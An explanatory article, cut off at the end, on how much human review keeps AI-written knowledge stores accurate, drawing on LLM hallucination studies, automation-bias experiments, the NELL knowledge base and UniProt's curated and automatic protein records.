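# Human review of notes written by AI: how much checking keeps a machine-maintained knowledge store trustworthy

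## What it means to review notes that a model writes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and update lasting collections of information, such as wikis, encyclopedia articles, medical records, and the notes that AI agents keep for their own later use. A knowledge store is any such collection, and an entry is one unit of it, such as a page, a note or a patient's record. Models write entries from sources (documents, recordings, data), and they make mistakes. Human review means people finding and fixing those mistakes. How much review a store needs depends on how often the model makes mistakes, how many entries people check, and how many of the mistakes in those entries they notice.

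A restaurant listing shows what reviewing a note involves. RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with errors marked by annotators, includes a data record for The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, California, with its address, opening hours and some customer reviews. Models were asked to write an overview from the record alone and explicitly told not to make anything up. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors from a model's internal workings, reprints the answer from Llama-2-7B, a small 2023 model. Shortened to three sentences, the answer is: The Lark is a restaurant and cocktail bar in Santa Barbara. It is open Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00. Customers praise the food, but some complain about the service.

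The sentences about the place and the reviews match the record, but the one about the hours does not. The Lark is closed on Mondays, and it shuts at 21:00 on every other day except Friday and Saturday. A reviewer could not spot the error from the sentence alone, since plenty of restaurants open all week. Mistral-7B, another small model, made the same mistake and moved closing time to midnight.

Larger and newer models still make such errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes models adding unsupported information even when given the relevant text. On a Google benchmark summarised in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, models of late 2025 scored between 62% and 74% for staying faithful to a source document. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading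 models questions about a synthetic archive of financial documents. They answered 83% to 89% correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 67.5% to 80.5% when it held many others too. The test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that several conclusions could change depending on how answers were marked. Answering questions also differs somewhat from writing entries. Even so, an estimate that one in ten of a model's unreviewed entries is wrong does not seem pessimistic.

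### Kinds of error

The model invented the Monday opening. Unsupported claims are a wider category than inventions and include any statement that the cited source does not contain, whether or not it is true. If the model had added that The Lark is popular with tourists, that may well be true, but the record doesn't say so. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a paper on tracing summaries back to their sources, calls this kind of statement an "out of article error". It makes sense to count the true ones as errors too, because a reviewer who has only the source cannot tell which ones are true.

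Many unsupported claims come from a small change of wording. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), the claim that 2023 "should still reach" a hoped-for $9 billion in domestic gross becomes the claim that 2023 reached it, which presents a forecast as a fact. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten categories of error for summaries of financial text, including dropped qualifiers like this one, swapped names, flipped negations and invented causes. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) lists misattributed and fabricated citations among the failures particular to scholarly writing.

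An omission is something important in the source that the entry leaves out. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) extracts factual items from the source, from a reference summary that serves as the standard for comparison, and from the summary under test. It counts an item as hallucinated if it occurs only in the tested summary, and as omitted if it occurs in the reference summary but not in the tested one. A reviewer can therefore look for inventions by going through the entry line by line, but looking for omissions requires some idea of what the entry should contain. That idea is a matter of judgement, since the Lark takes reservations, but whether a three-sentence note should mention it depends on who will read the note.

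An outdated statement was correct when the model wrote it but is now wrong. If The Lark changes its Friday hours, an entry listing the old hours becomes false though nobody edited it. Checking the entry against the original record won't reveal the error, because the record also has the old hours.

A carried-over error is an error in an existing entry that a model or a person copies into new ones. For example, a model might later use stored overviews to list Santa Barbara restaurants open on Mondays. If the overview of The Lark wrongly says it opens on Mondays, the list will include it, and a reviewer who checks the list against the overview will find that they match. Specialists who judged medical summaries for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) had a similar worry about published literature, and thought a summary should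 not repeat its source's mistakes.

Without other documents, a reader can therefore spot only errors that contradict another part of the entry or something the reader already knows. Some inventions and outdated statements can be caught this way. To find the rest, a reviewer needs other documents: the source for unsupported claims and omissions, a newer source for outdated statements, and the original document behind a copied entry for carried-over errors. Spot checks can also mislead. Sánchez documents one case in which Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, put fabricated claims beside accurate tables of numbers. A reviewer who checked a few of those numbers would have been reassured, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

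### What reviewers do, and when

The basic step in review is checking a statement against the passage it came from. How long that takes depends largely on provenance, the record of which source and passage an entry came from. Sánchez argues that every claim should carry a "receipt", a trace to the specific evidence for it, because the person who signs a document is responsible for it and can check a receipt before signing. He does not test whether receipts improve checking.

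A reviewer who finds an error can edit or delete. Editing keeps the entry useful, but the reviewer has to know the right statement and make the effort to write it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Deleting is quicker and removes a false statement just as well, but it can't fix an omission, and deleting a whole entry also removes whatever was true in it.

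People can review an entry before it is stored, which protects every reader but creates a queue, because a model can write faster than people can read. They can also audit the store later by checking a sample of its entries, but readers will already have seen any errors that turn up. Waiting for readers to complain takes the least work, but it only works for errors they run into. Someone who finds The Lark locked on a Monday may write in, but readers won't report a missing fact if they don't know it's missing.

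### Automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors that are in plain view. Psychologists studied this long before language models, in cockpits and control rooms where people supervised computers that monitored the instruments. In the 1990s Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, investigated it under the name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when contrary evidence is at hand. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem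 because the machine did not report it.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map never would. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

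The aid was still worth having, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for those without it. Students with the aid relied on it even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

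A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Some students worked alone and some in pairs. Some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some were taught about automation bias. Half saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. None of this made a significant difference to how many events they missed when the aid was silent. The participants were students in a laboratory, not professionals, but the result suggests that adding a warning or a second reviewer may not make review reliable.

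Later work found the same pattern with software whose output is closer to a written record. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group that had no alerts.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two in the same way. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) tried to bring them into a single theory, describe complacency as monitoring the automation less closely when manual tasks compete with it for attention. Automation bias, in the narrower sense, concerns what a person does with advice once it has arrived. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation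 Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Skitka counts errors of both kinds as automation bias. In note review, a tired doctor who signs the twentieth draft of the day without reading it is complacent. A doctor who reads the draft, vaguely remembers the visit differently and still lets it stand shows automation bias.

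When a model leaves a fact out of an entry, it makes the reviewer more likely to commit an error of omission, which here means failing to notice that the fact is missing. The missing fact is like an event that an automated aid did not announce.

Knowing about the problem may not protect a reviewer much. The participants in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) knew the purpose of the experiment and still missed some of the errors in the answers they read.

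### How many errors remain

A little arithmetic connects these quantities. Let e be the error rate, the share of entries that are wrong before review. Let r be the review rate, the share of entries that a person checks, and c the catch rate, the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds and corrects. A store of N entries then contains eN wrong ones. If reviewers choose entries at random, they will have reN of the wrong ones in front of them and will fix creN. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

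remaining error rate = e(1 − rc)

If 10% of 1,000 entries are wrong (e = 10%) and people review every entry but catch only a third of the errors (c = 1/3), they fix 33 entries and leave 67, so 6.7% of the store is still wrong. A third may be a reasonable figure, since Skitka's students resisted about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions, but experiments that plant errors in text and count how many of them reviewers find are a better guide to c.

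Only the product of r and c matters. A team that reviews half the entries and catches two thirds of the errors in them also ends at 6.7%. But r cannot go above 1, so the catch rate limits how far review can lower the error rate. To get from 10% to 1%, reviewers who read everything would have to catch nine errors in ten. With a catch rate of one third, the model's error rate would have to fall to 1.5% before full review could reach 1%.

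The formula makes some simplifying assumptions. Reviewers can catch more errors by checking suspicious entries than by choosing entries at random. If they delete wrong entries instead of correcting them, the store shrinks, so in the example 67 of 967 entries are wrong, or 6.9%. Reviewers also sometimes introduce errors. If they wrongly "correct" one in every hundred sound entries, they add nine errors, and the remaining error rate is 7.6%.

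The catch rate c may also depend on the error rate e, because people who seldom meet an error may stop looking for them. Stein argues this about AI tools in general in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that has no data of its own and lists three AI tools on its byline. If he is right, a better model will reduce the share of wrong entries by less than expected. In the example, halving the error rate to 5% would leave 3.3% of entries wrong if the catch rate stayed the same, but 4.2% if the catch rate also halved.

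### Why a lasting store is different

A chatbot's wrong answer usually misleads only the person who asked, but a wrong entry stays in the store and can mislead everyone who reads it. If people consult each of the 67 wrong entries 50 times, they read something wrong 3,350 times. People also come to treat an entry as a record, and can believe it over the people it concerns. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* describes the case of Horizon, an accounting system installed in about 14,000 British Post Office branches from 1999. Horizon was conventional software, not a language model, and it made calculation errors. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, for theft and false accounting, despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings about the software's flaws.

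In an LLM wiki, a set of linked pages that a language model writes and updates, the model may consult its own earlier pages when it writes new ones, so errors can spread. Suppose 6.7% of entries are wrong and each new entry draws on three old ones picked at random. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is 1 − 0.933³, or about 19%. Fewer than 19% of new entries will inherit an error, because the model won't copy the faulty statement every time. Errors that do spread are harder to repair. If someone corrects the hours in the overview of The Lark, the list of restaurants open on Mondays stays wrong unless somebody kept a record that the list came from the overview.

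## NELL: a knowledge base that grew for years with a few human corrections

A model that writes new entries from old ones can copy their errors. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, also built on its old entries. It extracted facts from web pages, stored them, and used the stored facts to find more. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the program in January 2010 and ran it day and night for more than seven years. NELL was not a large language model, and its entries were far simpler than wiki pages. An entry might record a single fact, such as that Pittsburgh is a city. But people checked very few of the entries, and the developers measured how often they were wrong.

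### From candidate to belief

The developers first decided which kinds of fact the store could hold. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a version with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which organisation has offices in which place. The developers supplied 10 to 15 correct examples for each category and relation.

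Four programs then looked for more facts. One searched two billion sentences from the web for phrases that often appear with known examples. If "mayor of" often comes before the names of known cities, whatever else follows it is probably a city too. Another looked for web pages that list several known examples together and took the other items on the list. A third classified names by their form, so a name ending in "peak" was likely to be a mountain. The last searched the stored facts for patterns and turned them into rules, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

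Everything these programs proposed was a candidate until another program, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted it to a "belief", the developers' word for an entry that the system treated as established. The integrator promoted a candidate if one extractor gave it a probability above 0.9 or if at least two extractors proposed it. The phrase extractor set its probability by a rule of thumb, 1 − 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of accepted phrases that pointed to the candidate. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so four phrases could get a candidate into the store with no other evidence. After each round, the extractors retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs. The integrator never demoted a belief.

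### Semantic drift

When a program trains on its own output, one mistake can lead to others. Researchers call the build-up of such mistakes semantic drift. Carlson and colleagues trace a case in the category of baked goods:

1. The store contains the belief that cookies are baked goods, which is correct.
2. On the web, "cookies" often comes before "are enabled in", because browsers have cookies too. The phrase extractor accepts "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good.
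3. With this phrase it finds "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites leave on a computer.
4. The program that goes by the form of words gives a high probability to anything ending in "cookies". Two extractors now agree, and the integrator promotes persistent cookies to a baked good.

The false belief then becomes a training example. A *New York Times* article quoted on the blog Moral Machines (2010) describes how NELL classed "Internet cookies" as baked goods. The program had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it classed files as baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". He corrected the entry by hand and restarted the learning.

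A reviewer would have correctly approved the first entry, "cookies". The error came from the phrase, which was not an entry. Deleting "persistent cookies" would remove one false statement, but the phrase could still produce others. How fast false statements multiply depends on how many old entries each new one draws on.

### The first 67 days

Carlson and colleagues ran NELL for 67 days, during which it completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about categories. They then divided the run into three periods, drew 100 beliefs at random from each, and had several people judge them. They also drew separate samples of 25 beliefs per period for 14 of the categories and relations. The table shows precision, the share of sampled beliefs that were correct, for the whole store and for four of those 14 categories and relations.

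| | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 90% | 71% | 57% |
| Record labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cities | 92% | 80% | 96% |
| Trophies won by teams | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Card games | 40% | 20% | 0% |

So the error rate e among new entries rose from 10% to 43%. Weighted by the number of beliefs in each period, overall precision was 74%, which means about 63,000 entries in the store were wrong. Chance can't explain the fall in precision from 90% to 57%, although with a sample of only 100, the 57% could be off by ten points either way. The judges accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, because NELL had no way to represent time. Counting outdated facts as errors would lower the precision.

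The errors were also very unevenly spread. Seven of the 14 categories and relations stayed above 90% in all three periods, while card games were bad from the start, because the web is full of casino spam. NELL filed strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games, a problem that someone could have found in a minute by reading a screenful of the entries. In the last period it added 2,472 entries to this category. If nearly all of them were wrong, as the sample suggests, this one category out of 123 accounted for about one in thirteen of the period's errors.

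Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed better extractors to maintain the same precision, and its mistakes led it to learn further mistakes. Their figures don't show how much each contributed.

People did very little during the run. After every ten rounds, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the newly found rules and rejected about 8% of them. One of the rejected rules would have recorded blogs in the media business as New York newspapers. Checking rules is efficient, since the approved rules that produced anything new produced about 70 candidates each. But rules could only add relations, which made up 5% of the beliefs, so the review rate r was zero for the other 95%.

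NELL's developers had planned to give it 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, or 11 to 17 hours over 67 days, which is more than it received. They suggested that people review the phrases NELL used to identify entries, as well as the entries themselves. A person can see in seconds that "X are enabled in" is a poor sign of a baked good, and rejecting the phrase prevents errors before anyone has to review them.

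### What the automatic checks did

Three automatic checks did part of the work a reviewer might have done. Mutual exclusion kept a candidate out of a category if it already belonged to an incompatible one, so a known city could not also be labelled an athlete. Type checks restricted relations in a similar way, so only a company could have a chief executive. The third check was agreement between extractors that work from different evidence. If two extractors are each wrong on 10% of candidates and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%.

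In his doctoral thesis, *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlson (2010) tested the checks by running the phrase extractor with and without them. For instance, starting from 15 correct examples of countries, the unchecked method learned phrases such as "war with", "invasion of" and "occupation of", which led it to accept North Africa and planet Earth as countries. With mutual exclusion, the extractor discarded phrases that often occurred with members of other categories and kept "nations like" and "countries other than".

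After ten rounds, average precision across 44 categories was 78% with mutual exclusion and type checks and 41% without. Some of this gain came from adding fewer entries, because the checked version promoted an average of 360 per category and the unchecked one 960. When Carlson compared equal numbers of entries from each, the unchecked version reached 62%, so the checks cut the error rate from about 38% to 22% without anyone reading the entries. Requiring the phrase extractor and the list extractor to agree raised precision to 90%, but left only 199 entries per category.

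This is better evidence than anything NELL's history offers about its human corrections, because Carlson changed only the checks. But the test lasted only ten rounds. The 67-day run had mutual exclusion and type checks throughout, and more than half of its beliefs had support from several extractors, yet precision still fell to 57%. Agreement between extractors doesn't catch errors when they share a weakness, as in the cookies example, where both relied on the same ambiguous word.

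People also had to set up the checks by specifying which categories exclude each other and entering between 1,780 and 2,670 correct examples. Errors got through where categories were missing. NELL later classified many computer scientists from other fields as machine learning authors, and *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) suggests that a category for human-computer interaction authors would have helped.

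They also point out that a program that learns on its own can detect whether its beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are true. Under "sports team position", NELL had correct entries such as "quarterback", but it had also learned to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions, so it accepted "cloud layer". It had no easy way to discover this mistake, which a person could see without any special knowledge.

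### The later years

After the trouble with cookies, people began to correct entries directly. The team now spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a web feature from autumn 2010. The Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010), a digest of the *New York Times* article, reports that the store held 390,000 facts and was 87% accurate.

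The corrections may not explain the rise from 74% to 87%. If the store still held all the beliefs from the first run, its overall accuracy would have been only 84% even if every later belief had been correct. So either many old errors had been removed, or the two estimates are not comparable. We can't tell which without knowing how the team arrived at 87%.

By July 2017 the store had grown to nearly 120 million beliefs, but this total included candidates at every level of confidence, whereas in 2010 "belief" had meant a promoted fact. Mitchell's slides, *Raising a Computer*, describe an earlier total of 90 million as "candidate beliefs". Only 3.81 million of the 2017 beliefs, about 3%, had high confidence, meaning that one extractor gave them a probability of at least 0.9 or several extractors proposed them. This standard is close to the old rule for promotion, so the 242,453 beliefs of 2010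 should be compared with the 3.81 million. By 2017 NELL could also delete a belief when the evidence for it weakened.

The later accuracy figures measure something different from the early ones. Mitchell and colleagues took ten saved versions of the store, from round 166 to round 886, which NELL reached in November 2014. They retrained NELL on each version and had it make new predictions from the same collection of web pages. They tested 31 predicates, their term for categories and relations alike: 18 categories and 13 relations out of 607 in all. People judged about 11,000 predictions. The resulting figures cover different sets of predictions:

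- Precision of 85% in the latest version refers to the ten most confident new predictions for each of the 31 predicates, 310 in total. For the top 25 it was 84%.
- Mean average precision, a score that rewards a ranking for placing correct predictions above wrong ones, covers the top 1,000 predictions for the same 31 predicates. It rose gradually, and was still rising in a later test that went up to November 2016.
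- For some single predicates, the developers give precision over the top 1,000 predictions. It was well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, and well below 50% for machine-learning authors and for which city is the capital of which country.

These results show that NELL got better at extracting facts and ranking them, but not what share of the stored entries was wrong, because nobody repeated the judges' 2010 check of a random sample from the whole store. The 85% isn't comparable with the earlier 74%, because it covers NELL's most confident guesses and the 74% describes its average entry.

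### What the human corrections achieved

In its first 58 months, NELL received 85,088 items of negative feedback, each marking a belief as wrong, an average of 1,467 a month, or 2.4 per predicate per month. The total was roughly one item for every thousand beliefs in the store at the end of 2014. Members of the project supplied most of the feedback in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website supplied much of it later.

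The review rate was higher than one in a thousand, because people must also have looked at correct entries, but Mitchell and colleagues don't report how many, or how much time people spent. If finding and marking an error took between 12 and 19 seconds, the work would have taken the 10 to 15 minutes a day that the developers first planned.

The best evidence that the feedback helped comes from rounds 100 to 166, when people supplied 31% of all the feedback NELL had received by late 2014. The version saved at round 166 was more precise than most of those from the next few hundred rounds, and Mitchell and colleagues think the feedback probably gave it a "temporary boost". The test left out every prediction that people had already labelled, so any boost must have come through retraining, with corrections to some entries making the program better at producing others. The boost seems to have worn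 off once the corrections slowed. But this is one high result among ten, and the developers did not set out to test the effect of feedback.

Over the longer run, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the corrections. While people were sending them in, the team added extractors that used live web searches and images, gave NELL new ways to infer facts, and enlarged its list of predicates. NELL also kept reading more of the web. Early corrections stayed among the training examples and could have kept helping long after people made them, so the rise in accuracy as feedback fell over the years doesn't show that corrections hardly mattered.

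The team could have separated these causes by starting two copies of NELL from the same store and giving human feedback to only one, since NELL's state depended entirely on its store. They report no such comparison. NELL's history therefore shows that a store can grow for years on a few corrections a month per category while its most confident predictions improve, but not that the corrections were the reason.

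## UniProt: protein records checked by curators beside records written by software

The UniProt Knowledgebase (UniProtKB), a protein database that biologists use worldwide, comes closer than NELL to showing what human review achieves. Experts review a small share of its entries, and software writes the rest.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is their order. Machines now read huge numbers of sequences from genomes, but finding out what a protein does takes laboratory experiments, which biologists have done for only a tiny fraction of known proteins. An entry in UniProtKB gives a protein's sequence and annotations, which are statements about the protein, such as its name, the chemical reaction it speeds up, or where in the cell it works. For most proteins, software predicts the annotations from similar proteins that someone has studied.

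Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt database, dates from 1986. It has 576,073 entries in release 2026_04, according to UniProt (2026), the consortium of European and American institutes that runs the database. TrEMBL, the unreviewed part, held 202,556,314 entries in release 2026_01, which UniProt (2026) announced in January 2026, but the consortium has since been removing many of them. In January, fewer than three entries in a thousand had been reviewed.

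*UniProt*, the consortium's latest overview (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024), doesn't give the number of curators who do this work. *Bioinformatics on a national scale*, a 2017 account of Swiss bioinformatics, puts curators at more than 60% of the Swiss-Prot group's staff and gives the figure "about 40 people", which could mean either the curators or the whole group. The Swiss curators work with others in Britain and the United States.

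### How curators write an entry

Biologists knew the human enzyme BLVRB for helping to break down heme, the iron-bearing component of haemoglobin, in the liver before birth. In 2023 a research team reported that BLVRB also attaches nitric oxide to certain other proteins, including the insulin receptor, and that this inhibits insulin signalling, so the enzyme's UniProt entry needed updating.

Curators begin by searching the literature for papers on the protein. They scan the results, usually reading only the abstracts, and then look more closely at the promising papers. They reject most of what they find. For the enzyme CYP4F2, they used 15 of 285 indexed papers, according to *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome*. For another protein, spastin, they set aside 77 papers that repeated what the entry already contained. They avoid review articles because they want to judge the original experiments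 themselves.

Next, curators turn the chosen papers into annotations. For BLVRB, as Bateman and colleagues describe, they wrote a prose summary and recorded the same findings in standard vocabularies that programs can search. They also created new records for the chemical reactions. In the entries for three proteins that BLVRB acts on, they marked the places where nitric oxide attaches, so the new finding changed four protein entries.

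Each statement carries an evidence tag showing its source. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that a reader can follow the tag to a publication, to a rule for copying annotations, or to the algorithm that produced the statement. The tag is close to the "receipt" that Sánchez wants for every claim, but if it leads to a paper, the reader still has to find the passage. Tags matter in Swiss-Prot too, because a reviewed entry can contain predictions that a curator has judged sound.

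Curators check a protein record largely by comparing studies. They verify the sequence, read work from several laboratories and often on several species, and note in the entry when findings conflict. Poux, Magrane and colleagues (2014) point out in *Expert curation in UniProtKB* that some errors in such databases are made by curators and others come from wrong results in the published literature.

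Curators also return to old decisions. They once rejected a paper linking variants of the DENND1B gene to asthma because the evidence was too weak. About four years later, in 2016, after other groups had published new experiments, they added the finding to the protein's entry and cited that paper and a newer one. Release 2026_04 revised the annotations of 506,048 entries, 88% of Swiss-Prot, and added only 332 new entries. A few dozen people can't have reread half a million entries between two releases, so software must have made most of these changes, and a recent revision date doesn't show that a person has looked at the entry.

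### How much people have to read

More than a million biomedical papers come out every year, and Swiss-Prot's curators fully curate 8,000 to 10,000 of them. Poux, Arighi and colleagues, most of them UniProt staff, asked in *On expert curation and scalability* (2017) whether people could keep up. They took 500 papers at random from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Of these, 452 were outside the database's subject and 19 contained material suitable for an entry. The curators compared the 19 with existing entries and found ten worth curating fully. From this they estimated that at most 2–3% of new papers, or 20,000 to 25,000 a year, need curating, and that Swiss-Prot covers 35–45% of those that do.

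UniProt's curators evaluate many more papers than they curate. Over six months, five curators evaluated 4,680 papers during their normal work, and 814 (17%) were relevant and new to the database. Poux and colleagues estimate that the whole team evaluates 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year. If each curator evaluated about 1,900 papers a year, as those five did, that would take 27 to 37 curators.

The coverage figure is uncertain. Ten papers out of 500 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, so on this evidence alone Swiss-Prot could cover as little as a quarter of the relevant literature or nearly all of it. A second count supports the estimate, since 42% of the relevant papers the five curators came across were already in Swiss-Prot. But the curators left out proteins with thousands of papers each, such as Ki-67, a common marker in cancer research that appears in more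 than 22,000 papers.

Poux and colleagues conclude that expert curation is scalable. This seems fair for human proteins, where Swiss-Prot has more than half of the relevant papers, and for a few other well-studied species, especially as many of the missing papers repeat each other. It is less convincing for other species, because Poux and colleagues also say they lack the resources to curate organisms with small research communities. Unread papers mostly lead to omissions and outdated statements in the records.

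### Wrong labels in four databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often databases list the wrong function for a protein. The study used 37 enzyme families from six superfamilies, and experiments had already established the reaction each family performs. Enzymes in the same superfamily share an ancestor and some of their chemistry, but each family performs a different reaction, so two enzymes can closely resemble each other and still have different functions.

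They then collected 7,255 sequences that carried the names of these families in Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL and two other databases: GenBank NR, an archive of sequences with the labels their submitters gave them, and KEGG, which describes metabolic pathways. Each sequence had to pass four tests, and failing any of them counted as a wrong label:

1. It matches the known sequence patterns of the superfamily.
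2. It matches those of the family.
3. It has the particular amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It scores high enough against a statistical model of the family.

Swiss-Prot's average error rate was at or very near 0% in four of the six superfamilies. The other databases had much higher error rates, as these averages for three of the superfamilies show.

| Share of wrong labels | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
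|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclases | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Enolases | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonases | 12% | 32% | 46% |

In the worst superfamily, the haloacid dehalogenases, the average error rate across these three databases was above 60%. Swiss-Prot had little advantage among the terpene cyclases, where 4% of its labels were wrong, and it had high error rates in a few individual families. It mislabeled one soybean protein as glyoxalase I, although a published experiment had shown that the protein was a glutathione transferase.

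The four tests seem to have been reliable. Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature on 1,155 sequences whose labels they had judged wrong and found experiments contradicting their judgement in six cases. When laboratories later characterised 27 more of the sequences, the tests had classified 26 correctly. A less strict threshold in the last test lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the wrong labels still counted as wrong.

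### How a wrong label spreads

Software often labels a new sequence by finding the most similar one already in the database and copying its label. In GenBank NR, one sequence had the label "mandelate racemase", but its features indicated that it was almost certainly a fuconate dehydratase, another member of the enolase superfamily. Eleven very similar sequences had the same wrong label. Software can then copy the error from any of these sequences to new ones, much as NELL's false belief about cookies led to more false beliefs.

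In GenBank NR, 85% of the errors were overpredictions, in which the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, if a sequence matches only the enolase superfamily, labeling it "mandelate racemase" is a guess. Schnoes and colleagues recommend using the safe, general label in such cases, here "member of the enolase superfamily", though they acknowledge that many entries would then give much less information about what a protein does.

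The share of wrong labels among newly submitted sequences rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005, even though prediction methods improved. Copying probably explains much of the rise. When Schnoes and colleagues mapped the sequences by similarity and date, they saw similar sequences with the same label accumulate around single early errors. They couldn't confirm the cause because the records didn't show how each label was assigned. Without that history, nobody can find and fix the copies of an error either. When the researchers later rechecked 111 wrongly labelled sequences, submitters or database staff had corrected only three.

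### What the comparison can't settle

Review may not explain all of the difference between Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, because curators don't choose their proteins at random. *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography* notes that UniProt concentrates on the most widely studied species. A curator working on a well-known enzyme can look up what it does. Many of the mislabelled proteins in TrEMBL may never have been tested, and for those a curator could at best replace a wrong label with a vaguer one. Comparing sequences within the same 37 families removes only some of this bias. To measure the effect of review properly, one would have to draw TrEMBL entries at random, give half of them to curators, and then test both halves.

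The 37 families were also harder than average to annotate, since each has close relatives with different functions. Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to whole databases.

Later laboratory work suggests that the problem persisted. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, published in 2021, reports tests of 122 sequences from one poorly studied class of enzymes, EC 1.1.3.15. The biochemists found four kinds of activity that did not fit the label. Extrapolating by sequence similarity, they inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be mislabelled. They still regarded the 2009 study, with its data from 2005, as the most comprehensive available. Neither study gives a current error rate for TrEMBL, because the software that writes it has changed many times since.

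### Reviewing rules instead of entries

Most of the curators' influence on TrEMBL comes through rules. According to *Shared resources, shared costs*, software first groups closely related Swiss-Prot proteins that curators have annotated well, then identifies the annotations they all share and transfers these to unreviewed relatives. In a system called UniRule, each rule specifies a group of proteins and the annotations its members should receive. A classification tool, InterPro, determines which sequences belong to the group.

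A rule's accuracy depends heavily on how narrowly it defines its group. A rule that named every member of the enolase superfamily "fuconate dehydratase" would repeat the overpredictions of 2005 on a large scale. Also requiring a match to the fuconate dehydratase family would remove most of those errors.

Rules can annotate far more entries than people could edit by hand. Bateman and colleagues report that 28.3 million UniProtKB entries now have links to descriptions of the reactions their proteins perform. Only 231,709 of these entries are in Swiss-Prot, or about one reviewed entry for every 121 unreviewed ones. A second system, ARBA, generates rules automatically. When its developers gave it a new set of family signatures, it produced 9,141 rules, which made nearly 120 million predictions for more than 20 million sequences. At ten minutes each, checking all the rules would take a curator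 about 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, while checking the 20 million entries would take more than three million hours. Bateman and colleagues don't say whether anyone checked these rules one by one.

A bad ARBA rule does more damage than a bad NELL rule, because the ARBA rules made about 13,000 predictions each, whereas NELL's approved rules proposed about 70. But staff can repair the damage more easily when an evidence tag names the rule, because they can find every annotation that came from it. Nobody could do this for the copied labels in GenBank NR.

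### A language model that names proteins

Rules can't name a protein that fits no known group, and for a long time TrEMBL listed such proteins as "uncharacterized". UniProt now uses ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research, to name them. The model takes a sequence of amino acids and produces a description in words. Its developers first trained it on about 30 million unlabelled sequences and then on labelled sequences of protein parts. They later combined the output of several models.

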